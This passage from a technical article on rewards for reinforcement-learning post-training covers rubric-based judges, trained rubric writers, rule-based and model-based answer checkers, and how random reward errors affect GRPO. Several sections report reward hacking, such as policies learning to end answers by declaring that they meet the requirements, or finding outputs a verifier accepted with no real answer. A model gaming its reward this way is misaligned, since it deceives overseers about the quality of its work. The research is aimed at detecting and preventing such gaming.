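| The question and the output only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

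Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first row and the last, and turning that reference into a rubric accounts for the other 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues state that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperforms grading against a reference, but that difference is 0.3 points, so the 4.2-point gain is more convincing. HealthBench also favours this kind of training because it grades with rubrics too, and GPT-4o-mini judged the policies in both training and evaluation. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that the policy learned something more general.

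Careful weighting of criteria does not seem to matter much. In another test, full rubrics scored 37.2%, and rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8%. Removing the criteria for common mistakes did not change the score, perhaps because models that write rubrics are poor at predicting other models' mistakes. Keeping only the essential criteria reduced the score to 34.9%.

### A worked example

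Suppose someone writes, "I took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets an hour ago and my head still hurts. Can I take more?" Answer A is short and tells them to wait until four hours after the last dose. Answer B tells them to take two more now, limit themselves to eight tablets in 24 hours, and check whether any cold remedy they are taking contains paracetamol. The question and answers are invented, but the weights follow the ranges in the published medical dataset, which gives 5 to an essential criterion, 3 or 4 to an important one, and −1 or −2 to a mistake.

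| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to leave at least four hours between doses | 5 | Yes | No |
| Gives the limit of eight tablets in 24 hours | 4 | No | Yes |
| Warns that cold remedies may contain paracetamol | 3 | No | Yes |
| Recommends taking more straight away | −2 | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **5** | **5** |

An answer can earn at most 12 points, so both score 5/12, or 0.42. (Taken literally, the formula also includes the −2 in the denominator, which would give a perfect answer a score of 1.2.) Answer B fails the most important criterion but makes up the lost points on two less important ones. If a GRPO group contained only these two answers, their equal rewards would not favor the safe one.

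Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights in their training runs by rewording mistakes as things to avoid. The last criterion becomes "does not recommend taking more straight away", with a weight of 0.9, and the others have weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7. Answer A now scores 1.9 out of 3.3, or 0.58, and answer B scores 1.4, or 0.42. The standard is the same as before, but the new wording and scale have turned a tie into a clear preference for A.

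Newer designs prevent such trade-offs. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an output fails any essential criterion, so answer B would score zero. On a hard prompt, however, every output may fail an essential criterion, and then there is no update.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, rank the criteria instead. Their rubrics contain hard rules, which an output either satisfies or breaks, and principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. If an output satisfies h hard rules and averages p̄ on the principles, its reward is

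$$S=h+\frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

The second term is always less than 1, so better style cannot make up for a broken hard rule. If the first and last criteria in the example are hard rules, answer A scores at least 2 and answer B scores less than 1. Outputs that break every hard rule can still differ on the principles, so a difficult prompt usually gives some training signal. However, if all the outputs satisfy the same number of hard rules, GRPO's rescaling can turn a trivial difference in style into a full-sized update.

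### Training the rubric writer and the judge

A prompted model often writes rubrics that make a judge less accurate. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured this on pairs of answers in which the worse one has the more attractive style. A judge based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 picked the better answer 61.0% of the time with no rubric and 62.4% with a random rubric that the base model wrote itself. Its accuracy was 74.7% with rubrics that GPT-5 rated as good and 49.3% with rubrics rated as bad. GPT-5's ratings depended partly on how well a rubric separated the right answer from the wrong one, so the gap partly reflects how the rubrics were selected. Still, the judge clearly follows the rubric even when it leads to the wrong answer.

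This has led researchers to train both parts. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, start with two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one as the rubric writer and one as the judge. Both first imitate existing rubrics and judgements. After that, they take turns:

1. The writer stays fixed and produces a rubric for each prompt. The judge reads it along with two answers, and earns a reward if it picks the one that the dataset marks as preferred.
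2. The judge stays fixed. The writer produces several rubrics for each prompt, and a rubric earns a reward if it leads the judge to the preferred answer.

If the rubric writer and the judge were trained at the same time, each would have to adapt to changes in the other. Training the judge first works better, because a rubric's reward is mostly noise while the judge is still poor. Average accuracy over ten sets of test pairs was 74.8% when the judge was trained first and 72.4% when the writer was. An earlier system whose two parts were trained separately, without reinforcement learning, reached 70.1%.

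### Judging one output or two

Xu and colleagues use a judge that compares two outputs rather than scoring one. To train a policy with it, they generate one baseline answer from the policy, always taking the most likely next token, and compare every sampled output with that baseline. They run each comparison twice, once in each order, and the reward is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on whether the output wins neither, one or both. A group of 64 outputs then needs 128 comparisons, instead of the 2,016 needed to compare every pair once.

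A pointwise judge fits GRPO more naturally but produces many ties. A rubric of five equally weighted yes-or-no criteria can give only six different scores. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that such scores were tied for 29% of the pairs in one dataset and 26% in another. With commercial models given no extra training, one writing rubrics and another judging, pairwise judging averaged 71.3% accuracy and pointwise judging 42.1%. Ties probably account for much of that gap. The gap was much smaller when the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 filled both roles, with pairwise judging at 58.9% and pointwise judging at 57.3%.

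The proposed remedy for ties is to use the judge's confidence, scoring each criterion as p(true) − p(false), the difference between the judge's probabilities for the two verdicts. If two outputs both pass, one with a probability of 0.99 and the other with 0.70, the first scores 0.98 and the second 0.40. On the first dataset, this turned 98 of 140 ties into correct decisions, compared with 63 for random numbers. On the second, it resolved 68 of 115 ties correctly, compared with 67 for random numbers, so the judge's confidence held almost no information about which answer was better. This is not very surprising, since a judge can be surer that one output meets a criterion without thinking that it meets it better.

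Jiang and colleagues also train the writer and the judge in turn, on the same kind of preference pairs. The judge scores each answer in a pair several times and is rewarded for each score that falls on the correct side of the other answer's average. The trained system reached 73.1% on the same ten test sets, below the pairwise system's 74.8%, but those tests consist of pairs, which suits a judge that sees both answers. When used as the reward in GRPO, the trained system raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's average on chat and instruction-following tests from 56.1 to 65.4, compared with 63.0 for the comparison-trained Skywork model.

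### Judges with tools and checkable outputs

Language models are unreliable at counting, but users often make requests that require it, such as a limit of 200 words or exactly three bullet points. Liu and Wang's judge can therefore write and run a short Python program. One test prompt asked for an answer containing the letter p at least 15 times, and the two candidate answers contained it 16 and 13 times. Liu and Wang's judge counted with one line of code and preferred the first answer in all six runs. Xu and colleagues' judge had written the same criterion but read the answers instead of running code, and it preferred the second every time.

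This judge and its rubric writer have 4 billion parameters each and learned by imitating a larger model. They averaged 69.1% over eleven sets of test pairs, compared with 66.3% for the 8-billion-parameter pairwise system. Most of the lead comes from prompts with explicit constraints. On ordinary chat in RewardBench, the smaller system scored 85.4% and the larger one 89.4%. Code helps only when a criterion depends on something a program can compute, which excludes judgments such as whether a story is vivid.

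Developers can also train a judge with verifiable rewards if part of its output can be checked. Yu and colleagues do this for questions about images. When a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time or a number, their judge only copies the relevant value from the policy's answer, and a program compares it with the correct value. They withhold the correct value from the judge, which might otherwise report it even when the policy had not given it. For other criteria, the judge assigns a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Training rewards the judge for following a fixed output format, copying the right values and assigning the right scores, but does not reward its written reasoning.

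This training raised the share of criteria that the judge graded correctly from 71.7% to 95.0%. Plain imitation of the same labels had already reached 94.3%, so reinforcement learning added very little. A grade counted as correct if it matched a vote among several larger models, so any mistakes those models shared would count as right answers. With about three criteria per answer, 95% accuracy still left roughly one answer in eight with at least one grading mistake.

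Even so, the rubric reward improved on a reward that checked only the final answer. Across three training sets, the policy averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 over 15 benchmarks with the rubric reward, and 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with the final-answer reward. The team used those same benchmarks to choose the best checkpoint of each run, so all six averages are somewhat inflated.

### Where comparisons return

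Most of these systems still use preference comparisons, although supporters of rubrics often present them as a replacement for preference data. Constitutional AI combines its principles with human comparisons for helpfulness, and Rule Based Rewards adds its features to a reward model trained on such comparisons. The newer models that write rubrics or judge responses are trained with rewards derived from preference pairs. Some of those pairs come from people, and others come from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model, so the training partly reflects another model's preferences.

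Kawabata and Sugawara use only such pairs. For each pair, they sample 16 rubrics and measure how far each one moves a judge towards or away from the labelled winner. They then train the rubric writer with DPO to prefer the most helpful rubric to the most misleading one, and train the judge to tell the two apart and ignore rubrics it considers misleading. With Qwen3 as the base model, average accuracy rose from 74.7% to 78.5%, as good as with rubrics from a model four times the size. With an older base model, Tülu 3, it rose from 55.0% to 58.3%, but rubrics from the larger model gave 70.4%, so a weak model evidently cannot write good rubrics just by selecting the best of its own.

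Training a rubric writer to produce rubrics that pick the labelled winner may also teach it criteria that don't fit the task. If people tend to prefer longer answers, "gives plenty of detail" is a successful criterion whether or not the user wanted detail. Liu and Wang provide some evidence that this happens. They first trained a rubric writer only to imitate a larger model, on examples filtered with preference labels. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning on human preference pairs. Accuracy on test pairs rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but F1 agreement with expert-written rubrics fell from 46.3 to 38.1 for prompts with explicit instructions and from 32.1 to 27.0 for chat.

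The criteria that disappeared were often plain requirements, such as writing the whole answer in Spanish, and generic ones such as accuracy replaced them. This happened because a rubric gets no reward if it leaves a pair of answers tied, and the Spanish requirement cannot separate two answers that are both in Spanish. But a policy could start writing in English at any point in training, and a rubric without the Spanish requirement would not penalise it. A criterion can therefore be worth keeping even if it never decides a comparison in the training data.

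### Written standards in released models

The large laboratories now train released models on much longer documents than the 2022 list of principles, though they publish less detail than the academic studies do. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. According to its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training. Claude also uses it to generate training data, including example conversations, answers that fit the document, and rankings of possible answers. As in the original method, a model compares the answers using a written standard. Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement how much of the reward depends on these rankings.

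*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI used written rules more directly, by training its o-series reasoning models on its safety specifications. The models first learn from examples whose reasoning refers to the relevant rules. During reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the specifications then scores the answers to safety-related prompts. The policy does not receive the specifications at that stage and has to recall the rules.

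For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI changed how its reward combines safety and helpfulness. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Rule Based Rewards adds the two, so a very helpful answer could in principle make up for a safety fault. When the scores are multiplied, an answer that scores 0 for safety gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal also gets little reward because it isn't very helpful, so a policy does better by declining the dangerous part of a request and helping with the rest.

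Rubrics are also used outside safety. Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, describes a judge that compares answers to open-ended prompts against several sets of written criteria. Some sets state general values such as clarity, and the company's staff wrote others for particular kinds of task. Another set is meant to prevent reward hacking. It prohibits opening with praise for the user or the question, and it prohibits explaining why the answer is good. The second rule addresses a weakness of judges that only read the answer. Liu and Wang later found that a policy trained against such a judge learned to end its answers by declaring that they met the requirements.

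## Programs that check answers, and models that do it instead

A verifiable reward comes from a deterministic check, such as a program that only compares an answer's final number with the correct one. Declaring that the answer meets the requirements may sway a judge, but it has no effect on such a program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifiable rewards and their errors, traces the term to the training recipe for Tülu 3.

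### Two simple checkers

To check a mathematical answer, the developer tells the policy to put its final result in a marked place, such as a box. A program finds the box, strips out spaces and formatting, and compares the rest with a reference answer. It may compare the two as strings, as numbers with a small tolerance, or as algebraic expressions. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

A program can check code by running the policy's output on unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the expected result. The designer can give a reward of 1 only when every test passes, or set the reward to the share of tests that pass. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) used the share. Its Python problems had three tests each, so a program that passed two earned 0.67. An output without a properly marked code block got −0.25.

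*What Broke & Why* (2026) lists the practical advantages of checking answers with a program. The program gives the same answer the same score every time, uses almost no compute, and doesn't require running a second model. Developers also know exactly what they are rewarding, which makes it easier to work out what went wrong when training fails.

### The choice of reward in DeepSeek-R1

These rewards became popular after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The team trained the first, R1-Zero, from a pretrained model without first teaching it to imitate human answers. They used GRPO with 16 outputs per question. The reward was the sum of a correctness score, from checkers like the two above, and a score for placing the reasoning between the right markers. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics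 competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, including models that grade each step. It had observed that policies hack such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates training. It also left the reasoning ungraded because it suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would limit what the policy could discover.

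R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, R1, the team therefore added another deterministic check, a reward for the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly less accurate.

For general requests, the team went back to learned reward models. It trained one to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared, and the other to score safety, using answers individually labelled safe or unsafe. The team used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. So the best-known success of verifiable rewards also relied on a small amount of training with preference comparisons.

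According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models now rely on verifiable rewards. These rewards are cheap and need no human labels, and developers have widely assumed that they are hard to game.

### Errors in the checkers

A checker's score is still a proxy reward, and checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Plesner and colleagues give this example:

$$\frac{1}{e^2}-\frac{1}{6}=\frac{6-e^2}{6e^2}$$

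A program that compares strings rejects a correct answer if it is written differently from the reference. Algebra software can recognize that two expressions are equal, but it may still reject "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and tests three common rule-based checkers on the outputs of a strong reasoning model. Over 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and only 78% on the hardest dataset. The problem grows as policies improve, because stronger models solve more of the problems whose answers are complicated to write down.

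Small changes to a checker's settings can greatly affect how many answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of popular checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. Two developers with the same dataset may therefore train on quite different rewards.

Under GRPO, a checker that rejects a correct answer can push the policy away from that answer. If two of four outputs are right but the checker accepts only one, the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the rejected correct answer gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the wrong ones. This does little harm if the policy learns to write answers in the accepted form. But if the checker rejects every correct answer to a hard problem, all the scores are zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

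Unit tests more often accept programs that are wrong. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and all three tests use positive numbers. A program that starts its running maximum at 0 passes every test but returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the original tests for a set of Python problems accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger set also rejected correct programs.

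Even a formal proof checker such as Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem.

Checking only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses and errors that cancel out as much as sound reasoning. Guessing rarely works on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but it succeeds one time in ten on a question with ten options.

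Multiple-choice options also let a model work backwards from the answers offered. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions. Scores fell from 69.1% to 62.9% for OpenAI's o3 and from 69.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Some of the drop is expected because producing an answer is harder than recognising one. But a reward based on the multiple-choice version would give full credit to a model that worked backwards from the options.

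Developers can look for many of these errors in advance. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) finds that realistic bugs cause checkers for mathematics, code and tool calls to accept whole classes of wrong output. It recommends testing a checker on many unusual outputs before training and examining the cases where strict and lenient versions of it disagree.

### Verifiers that are models

A model-based verifier is a language model that compares answers when a program can't do so reliably. It takes the policy's answer and the reference answer as input, often with the question, and outputs whether the two answers are equivalent.

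Aggarwal and colleagues needed a model to check answers because the answers to their training problems were equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. They collected 168 cases in which o3 and a popular rule-based checker disagreed, and according to human labels, o3 was right in 94% of them. The sample leaves out cases where both made the same mistake, so this is not o3's overall accuracy. They then trained four small models on the training problems, with a 120-billion-parameter model as the verifier. The small models improved on a benchmark of similar problems, and also on AIME, where a simple program can check the answers.

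Huang and colleagues tested a method that takes less compute, in which a rule-based checker runs first and a model checks only the answers it rejects. A policy trained this way with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with rules alone, but training took about 26% longer.

Using a model brings back the problem that DeepSeek wanted to avoid, because the policy can learn to exploit a neural network's mistakes. It may also make more mistakes to begin with. Gupta and Joshi report these rates from a study on a standard set of mathematics problems:

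| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |

Running the rules first and sending the answers they reject to the model would reduce only the share of correct answers rejected. If the two checkers' errors were independent, that share would fall below 2% (10.4% of 16.2%). But the model would still accept 33.6% of the wrong answers that the rules reject, so it has to be good at recognising wrong answers however strict the rules are.

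High accuracy on a fixed test is not enough to ensure this. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small verifier to check answers, and it became more accurate on held-out examples. But after about 450 updates of policy training, the reward rose sharply, and scores from GPT-4o, a stronger reference grader that took no part in training, later fell steeply. The policy had found outputs that the verifier accepted even though they contained no real answer. A different verifier, which gave its verdict directly instead of writing out its reasoning first, showed no sign of this problem.

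Model-based verifiers and rubric judges are both language models that grade text, but a verifier has a narrower task. It decides whether two answers mean the same thing, and a mathematician could settle any dispute about that. A rubric judge has no single right answer to compare with. It decides whether an output meets a set of criteria, and very different outputs may meet them equally well. The judge can misapply a criterion, and if the criteria are badly chosen, even an accurate judge gives the wrong reward.

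Some tasks fall in between. The judges in Gunjal's medical experiments could see a reference answer, but it was only one of many good answers, so a response could differ from it and still be right.

### Credit for partly correct outputs

Developers also have to decide how much reward to give an output that passes only some of its checks. Partial credit gives the policy something to learn from before it can solve the whole task, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also slow learning.

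They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two constraints to each, both of which a program can check. In one dataset, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with GRPO for 1,000 steps and 96 outputs per prompt. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint an output met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

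When the policy started out much more likely to meet one constraint than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When it started out about equally likely to meet either constraint, both rewards tended to work well. Experiments with two other small models gave similar results.

For example, suppose that in a group of 96 outputs, 1 meets both constraints, 50 meet only the easier one and 45 meet neither.

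| Outputs | Partial credit | Advantage | All or nothing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 meets both | 1 | 2.81 | 1 | 9.75 |
| 50 meet the easier one | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 45 meet neither | 0 | −1.04 | 0 | −0.10 |

With partial credit, the 50 half-right outputs have a combined advantage of about 44, compared with 2.81 for the one fully right output, so the policy mainly learns to meet the easier constraint. If fully correct outputs then become so rare that a group contains none, nearly every output scores 0.5 and the policy has almost nothing left to learn from. The all-or-nothing reward gives a positive advantage only to the one correct output.

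However, the all-or-nothing reward works only if the policy sometimes produces a fully correct output, because a group with no correct outputs produces no update. If 1% of outputs are correct, about 62% of groups of 96 contain at least one. If 0.01% are correct, about 1% of groups do. In the main experiment, this reward beat partial credit, but the policy learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the others.

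Shang and colleagues also found that, with partial credit, the policy quickly learned some pairs of constraints whose starting probabilities were very unequal. For some of these pairs, it learned neither constraint with the all-or-nothing reward. Starting probabilities are therefore a useful but unreliable warning. A developer can estimate them with little compute by sampling from the policy before training, and should probably try both rewards if fully correct outputs are rare but not absent.

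The same choice comes up with rubrics. A weighted sum of the criteria gives partial credit, while assigning a zero for failing any essential criterion is closer to all-or-nothing scoring.

### Tasks without an answer key

*What Broke & Why* advises developers to make tasks verifiable whenever they can. But Yang and colleagues point out that creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks can have several good outcomes, and which is best may depend on context, preferences or long-term consequences. The DeepSeek team makes a similar point about writing. For tasks without a reliable reward, the team used human-written training data and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

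R1's results suggest that verifiable rewards leave out much of what makes a good chat response. The final stage of training, which added the learned reward models, raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chat quality, from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME score barely changed, from 78.1 to 79.8. A language model grades AlpacaEval, and a language model also labelled the helpfulness data, so the gain may partly reflect preferences that the two models share. Still, more training on mathematics would probably not produce the same gain.

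Most of the qualities that alignment aims for have no answer key either. A program can check a factual claim against a reference, but honesty also depends on whether the model believes the claim and admits its doubts. A reply that seems tactful to one person may seem patronising to another. The harm from a set of instructions depends on who follows them and why, so an explanation of how to open a lock may help a locksmith or a burglar. Developers can turn small parts of these qualities into checks, such as whether a coding agent correctly reports that a test failed. For the rest, the reward has to come from the judgement of people or models.

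## How much random error a scorer can have

Every scorer described so far makes mistakes, and how many of them training can tolerate depends on what kind they are. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is good or bad. The probability of a systematic error also depends on some other feature of the prompt or output, as when a checker rejects every answer written as a fraction. A policy can learn to produce or avoid such a feature. Random errors are easier to handle because they give the policy no such feature to learn, and the theory for them is fairly complete.

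### Youden's index

Suppose that every output is either good or bad, and that the scorer returns 1 to accept it or 0 to reject it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the scorer accepts, which is 1 minus the false-negative rate (FNR). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. Youden's index, J, is the difference:

$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}=1-\mathrm{FNR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

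A perfect scorer has a J of 1. A coin flip has a J of 0 because it accepts good and bad outputs equally often. J is negative when a scorer accepts bad outputs more often than good ones. For the two mathematics checkers compared in the previous section, J is about 0.90 for the rules and about 0.50 for the language model.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show how J enters GRPO. A good output scores TPR on average and a bad one scores FPR, so their average scores differ by J. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both, which leaves the difference unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation σ. In a large group, the gap between the average advantages is therefore

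$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{good}]-\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{bad}]=\frac{J}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where q is the share of all outputs that the scorer accepts.

If a scorer has 20% false negatives and 10% false positives, and half of the policy's outputs are bad, J is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The scorer accepts 45% of outputs, so σ is about 0.497 and the gap is about 1.41. For a perfect scorer, σ is 0.5 and the gap is 2, so the errors reduce the signal by about 30%.

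The same errors reduce the gap more on a harder prompt. If only 5% of the outputs are good, the gap is 4.59 with a perfect scorer and 2.05 with the flawed one. About 70% of the outputs that the flawed scorer accepts are bad, because bad outputs are so much more common. The average update still points in the right direction, because the scorer is eight times as likely to accept a given good output as a given bad one.

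### Speed and destination

Rad and colleagues turn this gap into a prediction about a whole training run. Let p be the probability that the policy gives a bad output to some prompt, and η the learning rate. In the simplest case, with small updates and no KL penalty, p changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Learning is slow when p is close to 0 or 1, partly because the policy then rarely produces both kinds of output for GRPO to compare. As long as it produces both, everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

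- If J is above zero, bad outputs become steadily rarer and p approaches 0.
- If J is zero, the policy only drifts with the luck of sampling.
- If J is below zero, bad outputs take over, and more training makes the policy worse.

Rad and colleagues argue that as long as J is positive, it affects how fast training proceeds but not where it ends up. With a J of 0.5, they expect training to need roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect scorer. If the policy never produces a good output, no value of J helps, because there is nothing to reinforce.

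They tested this on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. Unit tests checked whether each program was correct, and the team flipped the results at random at chosen rates. Each row for a trained model in the table averages five runs of 1,410 updates.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
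| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change of direction at zero is very clear. The claim about where the policies end up has less support, since none of the noisy runs had caught up with the clean one when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say their runs were too short to settle the question.

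The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine how much harm random errors do. Rejecting 70% of correct programs did less harm than accepting 70% of wrong ones, probably because the formula gives a larger gap when σ is smaller. At the starting accuracy, the scorer with only false negatives accepts about 4% of outputs, so σ is small and the gap is 1.56. The scorer with only false positives accepts about 74%, and its gap is 0.68. In groups of eight, the gaps are closer, at roughly 0.75 and 0.60, because many of the first scorer's groups contain no accepted output and produce no update. Once nearly all outputs are good, false negatives become the more harmful error.

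With a KL penalty, random errors also lower the share of good outputs the policy ends up with. The ideal policy from the first section then multiplies the starting odds of a good output by e^(J/β). If half the outputs are good at the start and β is 0.25, the final share is 98% with a perfect scorer, 94% with a J of 0.7 and 77% with a J of 0.3. Training for longer doesn't close the gap, because the penalty by then balances the reward.

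Tolerance also varies between models for reasons that J doesn't capture. Gupta and Joshi report a study that flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts slow progress at worst. Another study in their survey flipped rewards independently, and scores fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Its training ran for a fixed number of passes through the data with a KL penalty and no clipping, and restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. A developer therefore can't rely on a positive J alone, even when the errors are random.

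### Errors that occur together

Plesner and colleagues examined whether it matters how errors are grouped. In their Python experiments, the policy wrote 16 programs per problem and each program faced three unit tests, so the results for one problem form a grid of 16 rows and three columns. They turned passes into failures and failures into passes at a rate p, in four patterns:

- each cell of the grid separately
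- a whole row, so that every result for one program is wrong
- a whole column, so that one test gives the wrong result for every program
- the whole grid at once

In each pattern, the false-positive and false-negative rates both equal p, so J is 1 − 2p.

Flipping the whole grid sounds the most destructive, since good programs then get low scores and bad ones get high scores. In fact it preserves the signal unusually well. If the clean scores are 1, 0, 0, 0, the flipped ones are 0, 1, 1, 1, and the advantages change from 1.73 and −0.58 to −1.73 and 0.58. Every advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. The policy therefore gets the right update with probability 1 − p and its exact opposite with probability p:

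$$\mathbb{E}[A']=(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A$$

At p = 20%, the average update points the same way as the clean one and is 60% as large. At 50%, the two cancel. (This is exact only for the update before clipping.)

At the same error rate, independent errors within a group can do more damage than errors that flip the whole group's scores together. Suppose all 16 programs are correct. Flipping every score gives 16 zeros, which produce no update, just as 16 ones would. If each program has a separate 10% chance of a wrong result, all 16 scores stay equal only about 19% of the time. Otherwise, GRPO rescales the accidental differences into a full-sized update that is entirely noise. These updates cancel on average, but each one still disturbs the policy.

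The experiments are consistent with this, although there were few runs. Without noise, the best validation score of Qwen3 8B was 0.900. With 10% noise, it was 0.891 when whole grids flipped and 0.893 when columns did, but 0.864 when rows did and 0.854 when single cells did. The last three patterns had only two runs each.

Plesner and colleagues studied whole-grid flips in more detail, with three to six runs at each rate. The policy scored 0.487 before training, and the table gives its score averaged over two fixed points late in training.

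| Flip rate | J | Late score | Difference from clean training, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The scores stay within about 1 point of clean training up to 20% noise and within about 2 points at 30%, then drop markedly at 40% and above. The intervals are wide, so a loss of nearly 3 points at 20% is quite possible. At 50%, the four runs differed so much that the interval is wider than the possible range of scores. The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs, all scored on the same 90 validation problems. The results suggest considerable tolerance but don't establish a safe error rate.

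Even at 50% noise, the policy could still learn to include a code block, because the −0.25 penalty for omitting one was never flipped. The runs' best scores averaged 0.599, above the starting score, though some runs later collapsed. Some of the improvement at lower noise rates may also have come from learning to finish an answer in the right format.

The noise was also mild because the team drew new errors each time a problem came up, whereas a real checker tends to repeat its mistakes. When they replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, in one run each. Both judges recognised over 90% of the passing results, so missed passes can't explain the difference in scores.

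### The dispute over spurious rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards, which have a J of zero and would be expected to produce only drift, can improve a model's accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each output a reward of 1 with probability one half, regardless of its content. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the correct answers. Rewarding outputs that matched a wrong answer raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and rewarding any output with a boxed answer raised it by 13.8.

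These rewards nearly always failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, so Qwen's gains probably came from what it had already learned. Before the extra training, 65% of Qwen's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although it had no way to run any. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, and the rest only 28.0% of the time. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

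Rewards assigned by coin flip can favour code because of GRPO's clipping. With a band of 0.2, GRPO stops pushing a token once its probability has risen or fallen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to the lower limit of 0.72 but can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, since no probability exceeds 1. Clipping can therefore block only downward pushes on such a token, so tokens that were already likely become more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, the dependable gain disappeared, and separate runs improved or got worse by chance.

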